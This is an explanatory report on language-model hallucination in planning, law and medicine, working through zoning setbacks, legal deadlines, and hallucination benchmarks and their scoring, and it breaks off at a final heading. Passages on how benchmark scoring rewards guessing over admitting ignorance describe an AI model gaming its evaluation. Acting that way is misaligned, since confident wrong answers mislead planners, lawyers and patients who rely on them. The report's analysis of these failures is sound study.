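# Hallucination and uneven recall of facts by language models in planning, law and medicine

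## How a language model stores and states a professional rule

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and planners, lawyers and doctors use them to look up the rules of their work. Some of the answers are false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A hallucination may be harmless in casual conversation, but it can do a good deal of harm when someone relies on it to design a house, file a lawsuit or write a prescription.

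The errors may also be uneven. A model that explains well why cities keep buildings apart can still misstate the distance a particular city requires. The reasons to suspect this start with what a professional rule consists of and what a model retains of it after training.

### What makes work regulated

Planning, law and medicine are regulated work, so the people who do it are bound by written rules. In Oregon, the City of Portland applies its zoning code to nearly all land and water within the city, and every use and development has to meet the requirements for its location. Those requirements apply even if they are unwise or another city has better ones. A planning textbook isn't binding, however good it is. Medicine relies more on guidelines and approved drug labels. A doctor may depart from these for a good reason, but can't justify doing so by accident.

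Most of these workers also need a license. States license lawyers and doctors, and practicing without a license is an offense. Most American states do not license planners, though they do license the architects, engineers and surveyors who work with them. Under the City of Portland's *commonly asked questions*, for instance, a new boundary survey has to come from an Oregon licensed surveyor, and an error in the boundary carries over to any distance measured from it.

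A wrong answer can also create liability. A client can sue for negligence, a licensing board can discipline its members, and an owner who builds too close to the property line may have to alter the building. A language model holds no license, so whoever relied on its wrong answer bears the consequences, at least at first. Portland's planners will spend 15 minutes on a simple zoning question by phone or email, but they direct anyone who needs a written determination to apply for a Zoning Confirmation Letter.

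### Four layers of one rule

Knowledge of a binding text has four layers: a principle, a general rule, a provision, and an exact number or code. In planning, for example, these layers range from why buildings stand back from the lot boundary to how far back a particular building must stand.

The principle behind the rule is the set of reasons for it. The City of Portland's *Single-Dwelling Zones* (2023), the zoning code chapter that covers most of the city's houses, lists them: light and air, separation in case of fire, access for firefighters, privacy for neighbors, and room to park a car in front of a garage without overhanging the sidewalk. Many planning textbooks include a similar list, and the reasons apply about as well in Manchester as in Oregon.

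The general rule, which follows from those reasons, is that zoning codes set a minimum distance, called a setback, between a building and each edge of its lot. The distance depends on the zone, and front setbacks are often deeper than side ones. In Portland, a site may also lie in an overlay zone or a plan district, either of which can change the usual distance, and the city measures setbacks horizontally, even on sloping ground. A planner new to the city could guess most of this before opening the code but still couldn't answer the question.

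The planner needs the provision for that, meaning a particular binding rule with its own wording, number, place and effective date. Here it is section 33.110.220 of Title 33, which binds only within Portland, its jurisdiction (the territory or authority within which a provision binds). The section refers to a table of development standards. For a lot in the R5 (Residential 5,000) zone, the table dated March 31, 2023 requires setbacks of 10 feet at the front, 5 feet at each side, 5 feet at the rear and 18 feet at a garage entrance. The City of Portland's web summary of the zones repeats those figures. In the next zone, R7, the front setback is 15 feet.

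Nothing in the reasons yields these numbers. Two other Oregon cities have a zone of the same name, and the City of North Bend's *Yards* and the code of the City of McMinnville set different minimums for it:

| City and zone | Front | Side | Rear | Garage facing a street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, R5 | 10 ft | 5 ft | 5 ft | 18 ft |
| North Bend, R-5 | 10 ft | 5 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| McMinnville, R-5 | 15 ft | 6 ft | 20 ft | 20 ft |

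Light, air and fire safety are presumably much the same in all three places. The garage column comes closest to a number a person could work out, since a parked car has a length, but that reasoning only narrows it to 18 or 20 feet. McMinnville also adds a foot to every yard for each two feet of building height above 35 feet, so a 41-foot building there needs a side yard of 9 feet instead of 6.

A provision can also include exceptions and conditions that change its main number. In Portland, no rear setback applies along an alley. If the houses on either side stand six and eight feet back from the street, the front setback may drop to their average of seven feet. Eaves may project two feet into a setback if they stay at least three feet from the lot line, so a 5-foot side setback has just enough room for the full two feet. A bay window that meets certain conditions may extend into 20 percent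 of the setback's depth, which is one foot in a 5-foot side setback. An answer of "five feet" can therefore match the table and still be wrong for a particular lot.

The principle also serves as a legal test. An owner who cannot meet the setback may apply for an adjustment, and must show, among other things, that the proposal will still serve the purpose printed above the standard. A planner therefore needs to know both the purpose and the standard itself. A model that handles only the purpose well would be useful for the adjustment application but of little use for the drawing.

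The R5 figures above should keep their 2023 date because Portland amends its zoning code often. The code's official page, *Title 33 Planning and Zoning* (City of Portland), lists 20 numbered update packets from April 2021 to March 2026. The March 2026 packet, *Update Packet #216* (Buckridge, 2026), mostly corrects typos and dollar thresholds and does not change the single-dwelling chapter. The City Council adopted a larger package, RICAP 11, on August 6, 2026, with effect from November 1 (City of Portland, *RICAP 11 documents*). The ordinance, *Amend City Code and improve land use regulations* (City of Portland, 2026), describes the package as 57 technical and minor policy amendments to the zoning code. Anyone planning to build on a lot should therefore check the current table.

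Legal rules run from general to specific in the same way. The principle that people should not face the threat of old claims forever leads to deadlines that differ by type of claim. Section 12.110(1) of the Oregon Revised Statutes sets the deadline for most personal injury suits at two years. In medicine, a drug builds up when the kidneys cannot clear it, so prescribers check kidney function first. The American label for the diabetes drug metformin lists a filtration rate below 30 milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface as a contraindication.

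### What training leaves in the model

A language model processes a zoning code as a sequence of tokens, rather than section by section as a planner does. Software first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and gives each one an identifying number. A section number such as 33.110.220 becomes a short run of tokens, like any other text. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

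The calculation depends on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Developers set them in a first stage called pretraining. They run the model over an enormous quantity of text, and at each position a training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty at that position is

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If p is 1 the penalty is zero, and as p falls toward zero the penalty grows without limit. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can write grammatical English, explain fire separation and, often, recite the law.

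Under that formula, training rewards the model for predicting text well, whether or not the text is true. A superseded code from 2015 trains the model in the same way as the code in force, and so does a real estate blog that miscopied the figure. Good predictions are still often true, because much of what people write is true.

A model completing the sentence "In the R5 zone, the minimum side setback is" might, to use invented figures, give "five" a probability of 0.6, "six" 0.25 and "ten" 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens. A system that draws at random from those probabilities will write "six" one time in four. The false sentence will have the same grammar and assured tone as the true one, and quite possibly the same section number after it, because the same calculation produced both. The reader normally sees only the word, not its probability. Always picking the most likely token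 would give the right answer for Portland in this example, but in a city where the most likely token is wrong, it would produce the same mistake every time.

Theoretical work suggests that some hallucination is unavoidable in pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) separated systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, from "arbitrary" facts, whose truth cannot be determined from the training data. They proved that a model whose probabilities match the data in a certain statistical sense must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at some rate, even if its training text contains no errors. A city's setback requirement that appears in no training document is arbitrary in this sense, because it cannot be worked out from other cities' figures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treated the problem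 as one of classification and argued that when a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, statistical pressure alone will lead it to generate some of the incorrect ones.

Their later paper also covers what happens after pretraining. A freshly pretrained model continues any text it is given, and may follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then on feedback. In the feedback stage, people, other models or automatic checks score its answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This further training makes the model answer like a helpful professional, and can remove some errors. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models still reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know",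 a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing the right setback therefore scores better on average by guessing, though few building departments would want it to.

Whatever a trained language model has learned about setbacks in Portland's code is spread across parameters that it also uses for French grammar and chess, rather than kept in a list. The model may still fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall, more than storage, as the main bottleneck for factual accuracy in leading models, with failures concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse the direction of the training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how a pairing that is common in the training text can also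 crowd out the one a question calls for.

Correcting a stored rule is awkward for the same reason. Buckridge's packet for the Portland code lists the pages to remove and the pages to insert. Researchers have methods for editing individual facts in a model's parameters, but the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory in parameters as often less transparent, and harder to edit safely, than memory kept outside the model. The alternative is to retrain the model, which is expensive.

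### Recall from memory and retrieval

A system can get around this by leaving the rule in its source document and fetching it when someone asks. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, divides a model's memory into its parameters, its context window (the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question), and an external store that must be searched. A model that answers from its parameters alone is recalling from memory. In retrieval, the system fetches documents through a search engine or from a database and places their text in the context window before the model answers.

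To answer the Portland question from memory, the model has to produce "five" from what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system turns the question into a search, finds the single-dwelling chapter, and adds the relevant passage to the model's input, so the model can copy the figure from the row for side setbacks. If the city changes that row, the next search can pick up the change without retraining, and the planner can open the same page to check the answer. *AI Meets Brain* lists quick updating and traceable sources among the advantages of external memory.

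Retrieval gives the model different text to work from, but the model still predicts its answer one token at a time. A search on "R-5 side yard Oregon" may return North Bend's rule when the question is about another city. Even when the search returns the right page, it may have little effect on the answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignore supplied text because it can conflict with what they learned in training.

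Users cannot always tell whether an answer came from a search or from the model's memory. Many chat products search for some questions and not for others, so two planners who ask nearly the same question may get one answer from the current code and one from memory. A link to the chapter is the usual sign of a search, but a section number alone is not, because a model can produce "33.110.220" from memory as easily as "five feet".

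## What counts as a hallucination and what the rates measure

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread. On one large test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a hallucination rate of about 70 percent but answers only about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Both percentages are based on the same wrong answers, divided by different totals. Rates also differ because researchers disagree about which errors to count.

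### Six kinds of error

Suppose a driver hits a cyclist in Portland on March 3, 2025, and the cyclist asks a chatbot how long she has to sue. Section 12.110(1) of the Oregon Revised Statutes gives her two years. The chatbot can fail her in at least six ways.

A model can invent a source by citing a decision that no court ever issued. The deadline in the same sentence may still be right, which makes the invention harder to notice. A model can also produce a misgrounded citation, where the source is real but does not support the statement. For example, it might write that the two-year deadline stops running while the claimant is in hospital and cite section 12.110(1), which contains no such pause. Or it can state a falsehood with no source, such as a deadline of five years instead of two.

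If a model told an Oregon claimant that she had three years to file, it would be giving her the rule of another place, Washington State. A superseded rule is one that used to be in force. If Oregon's legislature changed the deadline from two years to four next winter, a model trained this year might still answer "two years", which is true today but would then be false. The last kind is a reasoning error. If the two years began on March 3, 2025, the deadline would be March 3, 2027. A model that recalls the rule correctly but miscounts might give her a deadline of March 3, 2028, and she could lose her claim as a result.

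These errors call for different checks. Searching a legal database for the case name will usually expose an invented decision within minutes. A misgrounded citation takes longer to detect because someone has to read the source. Even reading the source may not reveal that a rule has been superseded or comes from another place, since the text can be genuine and match the model's answer exactly.

### How different definitions judge one answer

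The broad definition of hallucination covers all six. Researchers who build tests need something they can score, so they usually settle on something narrower.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, compares short answers with reference answers. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the company's different method for legal drafting in its notes on related tests. In Harvey LAB-AA, AI agents produce documents for 120 legal tasks, and judges check each document against the task's source documents. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

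The two methods catch different errors:

| Kind of error | Comparison with a reference answer | Comparison with supplied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Missed, unless the question asks for the source | Caught |
| Misgrounded citation | Missed | Caught, if the cited text is in the file |
| False statement without a source | Caught | Caught |
| Rule of another place | Caught | Caught, if the file contains the right rule |
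| Superseded rule | Caught, if the reference is current | Missed, if the file is equally old |
| Reasoning error | Caught, if it changes the final answer | Caught, if the judge reworks the step |

Some researchers instead define a hallucination as a contradiction of the model's input or its training data. Jackson and colleagues reject that definition and judge output against authoritative sources, which seems right for regulated work. If a model repeats a deadline from its training data that the legislature has since repealed, its answer is wrong but doesn't contradict that data.

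Now suppose the chatbot tells the cyclist that she has two years to sue under section 12.110(1), that the Oregon Supreme Court confirmed this in *Hale v. Ridgeway Transit*, and that she must therefore file by March 3, 2028. (The case is invented for this example.) The answer makes four claims. The two-year deadline and the section number are right, but the case does not exist and the filing date is a year late.

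This answer would pass a test that covers only the number of years and fail one that covers the filing date. A claim-by-claim check would find two failures in four claims, or 50 percent, and a grader applying the Harvey LAB-AA rule would give the answer no credit. A lawyer who uses "hallucination" only for made-up authorities would find one. The same answer can therefore raise or lower a model's hallucination rate, depending on the counting method. None of these counts measures harm. The invented case would embarrass a lawyer who cited it in court, but the cyclist would lose her claim because of the wrong date.

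### The measures

Most tests with short answers sort them into four groups. Let c be the number of correct answers, w the wrong ones, m the partly correct ones and a the abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The total number of questions is N = c + w + m + a. The main measures are then:

Accuracy = c / N

Wrong-answer share = w / N

Wrong-when-not-right rate = w / (w + m + a)

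Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

Artificial Analysis calls the third of these measures the "hallucination rate". It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance.

Imagine a model that answers 100 questions about setbacks and gets 60 right, 10 wrong and 5 partly right, and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 60 percent and its wrong-answer share is 10 percent. Its wrong-when-not-right rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent, and its net score is 50. Anyone who knows the accuracy and the wrong-when-not-right rate can recover the wrong-answer share:

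Wrong-answer share = wrong-when-not-right rate × (1 − accuracy)

A planner who already has an answer on the screen needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Abstentions are irrelevant to that, so the figure to use is w / (c + w + m). For the imaginary model, it is 10 out of 75, or about 13 percent.

Long answers need another measure, because one memo can contain dozens of statements. The grader splits the text into separate claims, checks each one, and reports

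Share of claims that fail = failed claims / claims checked

HalluHard, a benchmark of long answers with citations, measures the share of individual claims that fail. That share depends on how finely the grader divides the text, and padding an answer with true statements lowers it. A memo with 39 true background statements and one wrong filing deadline has a failure share of 2.5 percent. If the test instead counted memos with at least one false claim, the whole memo would count as a failure.

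The net score is meant to remove the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticized. With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing pays on average only when

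p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50 percent. A building department would presumably want a higher threshold. If one wrong answer about a setback did as much harm as nine right ones did good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90 percent.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The 70 percent figure comes from AA-Omniscience. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, none of them planning: law; health; business; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

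An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, it drew facts from official documentation and other recognized publications, using the latest edition where possible, and turned each into a question with one short, exact answer. It then removed questions that were too similar or too easy and rewrote ambiguous ones. For example, a draft asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about a 2020 Privy Council decision. The agent also discarded questions that only tested familiarity with a particular document, such as the date a manual was last modified. It made an exception for law, because lawyers need to know the section or provision.

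The designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult enough.

The model has no documents or search tool during the test, so it must answer from memory. It is told to give only the answer, and to say so if it does not know, since that is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades the reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and an admission of uncertainty counts as an abstention. Section numbers and other identifiers must match exactly. In a law example about a 1963 Arkansas case, the model's answer counts as wrong because it places the farm in Polk County instead of Faulkner County.

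The grading instructions are slightly inconsistent. Under them, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28. This inconsistency can change accuracy slightly but not the share of wrong answers, because neither reply counts as wrong.

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36 percent. GPT-5 reached 39 percent accuracy at its high reasoning setting, but it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the questions it did not get right. That works out to wrong answers on about 49 percent of all questions and a net score near −10.

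Those results are now well out of date. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the same version of the test on Claude Fable 5.1 and measured 67.2 percent accuracy and a wrong-when-not-right rate of 72.6 percent. That gives a wrong-answer share of 23.8 percent and a net score of about 43. Models improved greatly in ten months, mostly by recalling more facts. GPT-5's wrong-when-not-right rate was only slightly higher than Fable's, but GPT-5 missed nearly twice as many questions.

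In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. It removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and switched to a different grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed.

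Within version 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including this one, in August 2026, and scores rose slightly. Some results also mix two models, because Anthropic's servers can pass a request to another Claude model when a safety check flags a request to Fable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9 percent of the questions when it tested Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little.

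Artificial Analysis has published rankings for law and health, but not rates. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and xAI's Grok 4 led in health. Both at launch and now, the domain chart colors each model on a scale from the worst to the best score in that domain. It shows which model does best in law, but not what share of that model's legal answers is wrong, or whether law is harder for models than health. The 600 questions released with version 1 cannot fill this gap, since they are too few, according to Jackson and colleagues, to give reliable results by domain.

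### Equal net scores, unequal risks

In the results for version 1.1, the top model depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest wrong-when-not-right rate, 4 percent. A third-party aggregator lists Fable with 68.4 percent accuracy and a 70 percent wrong-when-not-right rate, and Argon with 48.3 percent accuracy and a 4.3 percent rate.

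The rounded official figures are consistent with these. Fable's official net score is 46, so it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22 percent of questions wrongly, which is 69 percent of the 32 percent it did not get right. Argon is outside the top three on net score, so it cannot have scored above Fable's 46. Its rate is 4 percent, so its accuracy is at most about 48 percent.

With the aggregator's figures, the two models compare as follows:

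| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| Wrong | 22.1 | 2.2 |
| Partly correct or abstained | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |

Fable and Argon have nearly the same net score, but Fable gives 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Excluding partly correct answers, about 24 percent of Fable's answers to these questions are wrong, compared with about 4 percent of Argon's. Argon gives no full answer to about half the questions, so its user has to look up far more.

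The tie also depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract half a point for a wrong answer, which would put Fable at 57 and Argon at 47. A penalty of three points would put Fable at 2 and Argon at 42. A student exploring an unfamiliar area of law might reasonably prefer Fable, while a pharmacist who must act on the answer and has no time to check it should prefer Argon. The one-point penalty is a convention and isn't based on any study of the consequences of errors in these professions.

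Artificial Analysis combines the same results differently in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent and 100 percent minus the wrong-when-not-right rate counts for 5 percent. That formula gives Argon 9.6 points out of 15 and Fable 8.3, which helps explain why Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits the model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Oddly, the formula would also give the full 5 points to a model that refused every question, because its wrong-when-not-right rate would be zero.

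A low rate on its own is therefore little evidence of how much a model knows. A small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Claude 4.5 Haiku, another small model, had a rate of 26 percent on version 1 and an accuracy of 16 percent. It answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered nearly the same share wrongly on that version, though its rate was almost three times as high. Haiku abstained more readily but had many more gaps in its knowledge.

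A newer model does not always have a lower hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also attempted more of the questions it could not answer, and its rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. The additional right and wrong answers canceled out, so both models had a net score of about 43. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for its Mythos models. Version 5.1 abstains less often than version 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net result. Training can make a model more or less likely to abstain, so the rate depends partly on the developer's choices.

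A model can do well on both measures. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, has the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, and a rate of 11 percent. Those two figures imply that it gets about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with a net score of 48.

### Hard questions and ordinary work

None of these percentages is the chance that a model will mislead a planner on an ordinary Tuesday. The designers removed easy questions, and easy questions make up much of professional work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of an office's questions are routine and a model gets 1 percent of them wrong, while the other 5 percent are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience and it gets 22 percent of them wrong. The overall wrong-answer share is

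0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 22% = 2.05%

An office that asked mostly about obscure provisions would see a rate much closer to 22 percent. The mix of questions differs from one office to the next, and the benchmark cannot measure it.

Other features of the test make it easier than practice. Every question includes the context needed for a single correct answer, whereas a client may forget to say which city the lot is in or when the accident happened. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and few users tell a chatbot this. A short reply also avoids most of the errors a memo could contain. A grader would accept "five feet" for Portland's side setback, even if an exception applies to the lot in question. Because the model is not allowed to explain its answer or cite anything, the test cannot detect misgrounded citations.

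Many professionals also use systems that search before answering, and a test of a model's memory cannot predict how well those systems work. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks (2025) score a model separately on answering from memory, using a search tool, staying faithful to a supplied document and answering questions about images. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55 percent on the search test and by 35 percent on the memory test. A single model therefore has several factual error rates, and the relevant one depends on how the office has set it up.

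All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

The more serious gap for regulated work is that AA-Omniscience tests almost only particulars, such as dates, names, numbers and sections, and has no matching set of questions about the principles behind them. Even a full table of results for law therefore could not show whether a model recalls Portland's setback distances less reliably than the reasons for requiring setbacks.

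## General principles against specific regulations: the evidence from planning

Planning examinations, unlike AA-Omniscience, cover both general principles, such as how cities grow, and specific regulations, such as what the planning statute requires. Researchers have put both kinds of question to dozens of language models. The first large test seemed to show that models do worse on regulations. Some evidence supports that claim, but the best of it comes from a different test.

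A clean comparison would test models on both the general purpose and the specific requirements of a single rule, using the same question format. For Portland's side setback, the questions would be why the city requires one, what a setback is, and how many feet the R5 zone requires. Each question would have four options, with equally plausible wrong answers. The main planning benchmarks only approximate this because most of them compare whole subjects, and a subject called "regulations" can include much general knowledge.

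### China's planning examination

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 300 questions from China's 2022 qualification examination for registered planners. A hundred questions cover fundamental principles, such as land use, spatial layout and urban development. Another hundred cover professional knowledge from eight related fields, including architecture, transportation, economics and ecology. The remaining hundred cover management and regulations, including planning law, technical standards, approval procedures and professional ethics. People need 60 correct answers in each subject to pass, and about one candidate in ten does.

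In each subject, 80 questions have one right answer among four options. The other 20 have two to four right answers among five options, so random guessing would score 20.8 percent overall. The researchers took the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer. The models therefore could not abstain, and the share of wrong answers is 100 percent minus the accuracy.

Only one model, Alibaba's Qwen2-70B, passed all three subjects. Zheng and colleagues report average accuracies of 38.2 percent on principles, 44.2 percent on professional knowledge and 34.5 percent on regulations. They write in their abstract that 70 percent of the models did worse on regulations than on the other subjects.

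The individual scores in the paper give slightly different averages, with 43.8 percent for professional knowledge and 36.0 percent for regulations. This narrows the gap between principles and regulations from 3.7 points to 2.3. Regulations were the lowest-scoring subject for 14 of the 25 models (56 percent), and for two of them the margin was a single question.

The gap also disappears for about half of the models. Twelve of the 25 are Chinese, and the other 13 belong to series trained mainly on English (Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT). Zheng and colleagues give averages for the two groups only for regulations. The other group averages below were calculated for this report from their scores.

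| Average accuracy (%) | Principles | Professional knowledge | Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Chinese models | 45.6 | 55.7 | 45.9 |
| 13 English-primary models | 31.5 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| All 25, recalculated | 38.2 | 43.8 | 36.0 |
| All 25, as printed | 38.2 | 44.2 | 34.5 |

The Chinese models did about equally well on principles and regulations; six scored higher on principles and six on regulations. The English-primary models scored an average of 4.7 points higher on principles. Six of them, all early LLaMA or Gemma versions, scored about as well as guessing would. The other seven averaged 38.4 percent on principles and 32.1 percent on regulations, a wider gap of 6.3 points, so the six weak models did not cause the difference.

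The English-primary models trail the Chinese models by 14 points on principles, 23 on professional knowledge and 19 on regulations. If they lacked only knowledge of Chinese law, the gap should be largest on regulations. It is largest on professional knowledge, the most general of the three subjects, so something else must explain part of the deficit, perhaps weaker Chinese or the age of the models. Zheng and colleagues report relative gaps of only 8.9 percent on principles and 1.8 percent on professional knowledge, against 41.7 percent on regulations, but their own scores give 31 percent for principles and 41 percent for professional knowledge.

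The scores are noisy as well. GPT-4o-mini answers 30 regulation questions correctly in the main results, but 37 when it is the baseline for a later experiment in the same paper. That difference is larger than any gap between principles and regulations in the group averages. The results for LLaMA3-8B-base and LLaMA3.1-70B match in every column to within a tenth of a point, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out barely changes the averages.

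The test therefore gives weak support to the idea that models know principles better than regulations. At most, it shows that this is true of models working outside their main language and legal system. None of the 25 models is newer than mid-2024. The two that scored highest on regulations, Qwen2-70B and Qwen1.5-110B, did better on regulations than on principles.

### What textbooks added

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned ten models, training them further on 31,334 questions with answers drawn from seven planning textbooks and eight years of past examinations. They report a relative improvement of 2.1 percent on regulations, where the average score rose from 38.3 to 39.1 percent, or less than one extra correct answer per hundred questions. Scores on professional knowledge stayed level, and scores on principles fell by one point.

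The training material may explain why so little changed. About four-fifths of the examples came from textbooks, and ChatGPT wrote them under instructions to keep the questions broad and avoid particularly detailed ones. This would be a reasonable way to teach the purpose of planning, but a poor way to teach specific rules such as the minimum width of a road.

Retrieval helped more, but unevenly. The researchers connected GPT-4o-mini to two versions of a store of textbooks and past exam questions, one with the original text and one they had rewritten as questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

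| GPT-4o-mini | Principles | Professional knowledge | Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 33 | 37 | 37 |
| Retrieval, original text | 43 | 64 | 44 |
| Retrieval, questions and answers | 48 | 62 | 49 |
| Worked examples of reasoning, no documents | 51 | 63 | 53 |

(The paper prints 48 for regulations with the original text, but the scores for its two question types give 44.)

Retrieval added at least 25 points on professional knowledge but only 7 to 12 on regulations. The store held textbooks and old examinations instead of the regulations themselves, so the smaller gain does not show that retrieval works badly for rules. GPT-4o-mini gained more on regulations from worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, without any documents, than from retrieval. Some of its wrong answers evidently came from faulty reasoning and not from missing facts.

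### A test where regulations come out ahead

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, found no deficit in language models' performance on regulations. Their benchmark, UPBench, has 405 scenarios in a Chinese and an American version. The scenarios cover principles, work across disciplines, governance (laws, permits and procedures) and planning practice. Most of the 25 models tested are small ones with downloadable weights, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. The three commercial models are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models would probably score higher.

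The models averaged 68.8 percent on governance and 67.6 percent on principles. The averages for all four areas of planning fall between 65.6 and 69.3 percent, so the area made little difference. The results seem to have changed during the work. In one chart, the four averages range from 48.2 to 72.4 percent under "original findings", a spread of 24 points, but differ by less than 4 points under "verified data". In the abstract, Deng and colleagues still say the models have a "persistent incapacity" in interpreting the regulations of particular jurisdictions, which would fit the original spread better than the verified one.

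The abstract is also misleading about recall. According to it, models handle analysis better than factual recall, but recall has the highest average of the five levels of thinking that the benchmark distinguishes:

| Level | Typical task | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6 |
| Analyze | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8 |
| Apply | Solve a planning scenario | 76.2 |
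| Understand | Pick every correct statement | 55.3 |
| Evaluate | Supply the exact term for a description | 37.9 |

Deng and colleagues interpret the low score for "Understand" as a failure to grasp how planning concepts relate to one another, but the question format is a simpler explanation. Picking every correct statement is much harder than picking one, and the models in the Chinese examination also did far worse on questions with several right answers. The "Evaluate" tasks test recall more than judgment, since the model has to produce a term without options to choose from. Models may therefore recall a planning fact much better when they see it in a list than when they have to supply it.

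Governance scores drop from 93.3 percent on "Remember" to 76.3 percent on "Apply". Deng and colleagues attribute this drop to "regulatory hallucination", in which a model confidently invents requirements by mixing pieces of real ones. But the average "Apply" score across all four areas is almost the same, at 76.2 percent, so governance falls further than the rest only because it starts higher.

Their main example is a true-or-false question about whether towns, "according to the general laws of urban development", usually grow spontaneously and without clear planning guidance. The expected answer is "false", because Chinese policies on townships and rural revitalization guide the growth of towns. Several models answered "true", agreeing with a mistaken generalization in the question. Here too, none of them made up a regulation, a number or a citation. Deng and colleagues file the question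 under principles, not governance. The printed question does not mention China, so the mistake is more understandable if a model answered for towns in general.

Models may well invent planning rules, and planners who have used one for long have probably seen it happen. Deng and colleagues call this the most frequent failure but give no count, and true-or-false questions detect it poorly. A better test would be to ask an open question about a requirement and compare the answer with the code.

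The wording of the American questions may help explain why scores on governance were so high. Deng and colleagues adapted them from Chinese examination questions, replacing any Chinese permit with its nearest American equivalent, such as a conditional use permit or a site plan approval. The resulting questions cover the kinds of instruments planners use and the order in which they apply. Of the four layers of a rule, most of this belongs to the general rule. A model could do well on it without knowing the side setback in any American city.

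The eight American-made models scored on average 13.6 points higher on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, while the Chinese-made models scored 1.7 points lower. Three models account for most of the 13.6-point gap, and the median gap is only about 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest gap, with 97.5 percent on American recall questions and 40.7 percent on Chinese ones. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 65.4 percent on the same Chinese questions, so a technical problem with Gemini's answers seems at least as likely as ignorance of Chinese planning. There is better evidence for an effect of jurisdiction in law.

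### Building codes give a clearer answer

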